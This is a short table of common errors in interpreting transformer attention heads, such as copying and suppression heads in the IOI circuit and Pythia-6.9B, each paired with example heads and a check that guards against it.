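| Assuming that a copying head passes on a token | L5H5 and L6H9 in the IOI circuit | Change the names but keep their positions, then do the reverse |
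| Treating suppression of one answer as support for another | L10H7 and L11H10 | Look at the two logits separately, and put the true answer in the prompt |
| Taking the subject of a token list for the head's role | L21H7 and L24H5 in Pythia-6.9B | Measure the head's effect separately for each type of answer |
| Missing a head that copies whole words (suspected for weight-based scores) | Concept induction heads | Apply the OV matrix to the stream at the word's last token and look for its first token |
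| Averaging several functions | L10H2 | Score names, digits and other groups of tokens separately |
| Judging heads one at a time | Previous-token heads | Add the OV matrices of heads in the same layer that attend to the same place, then score the sum |
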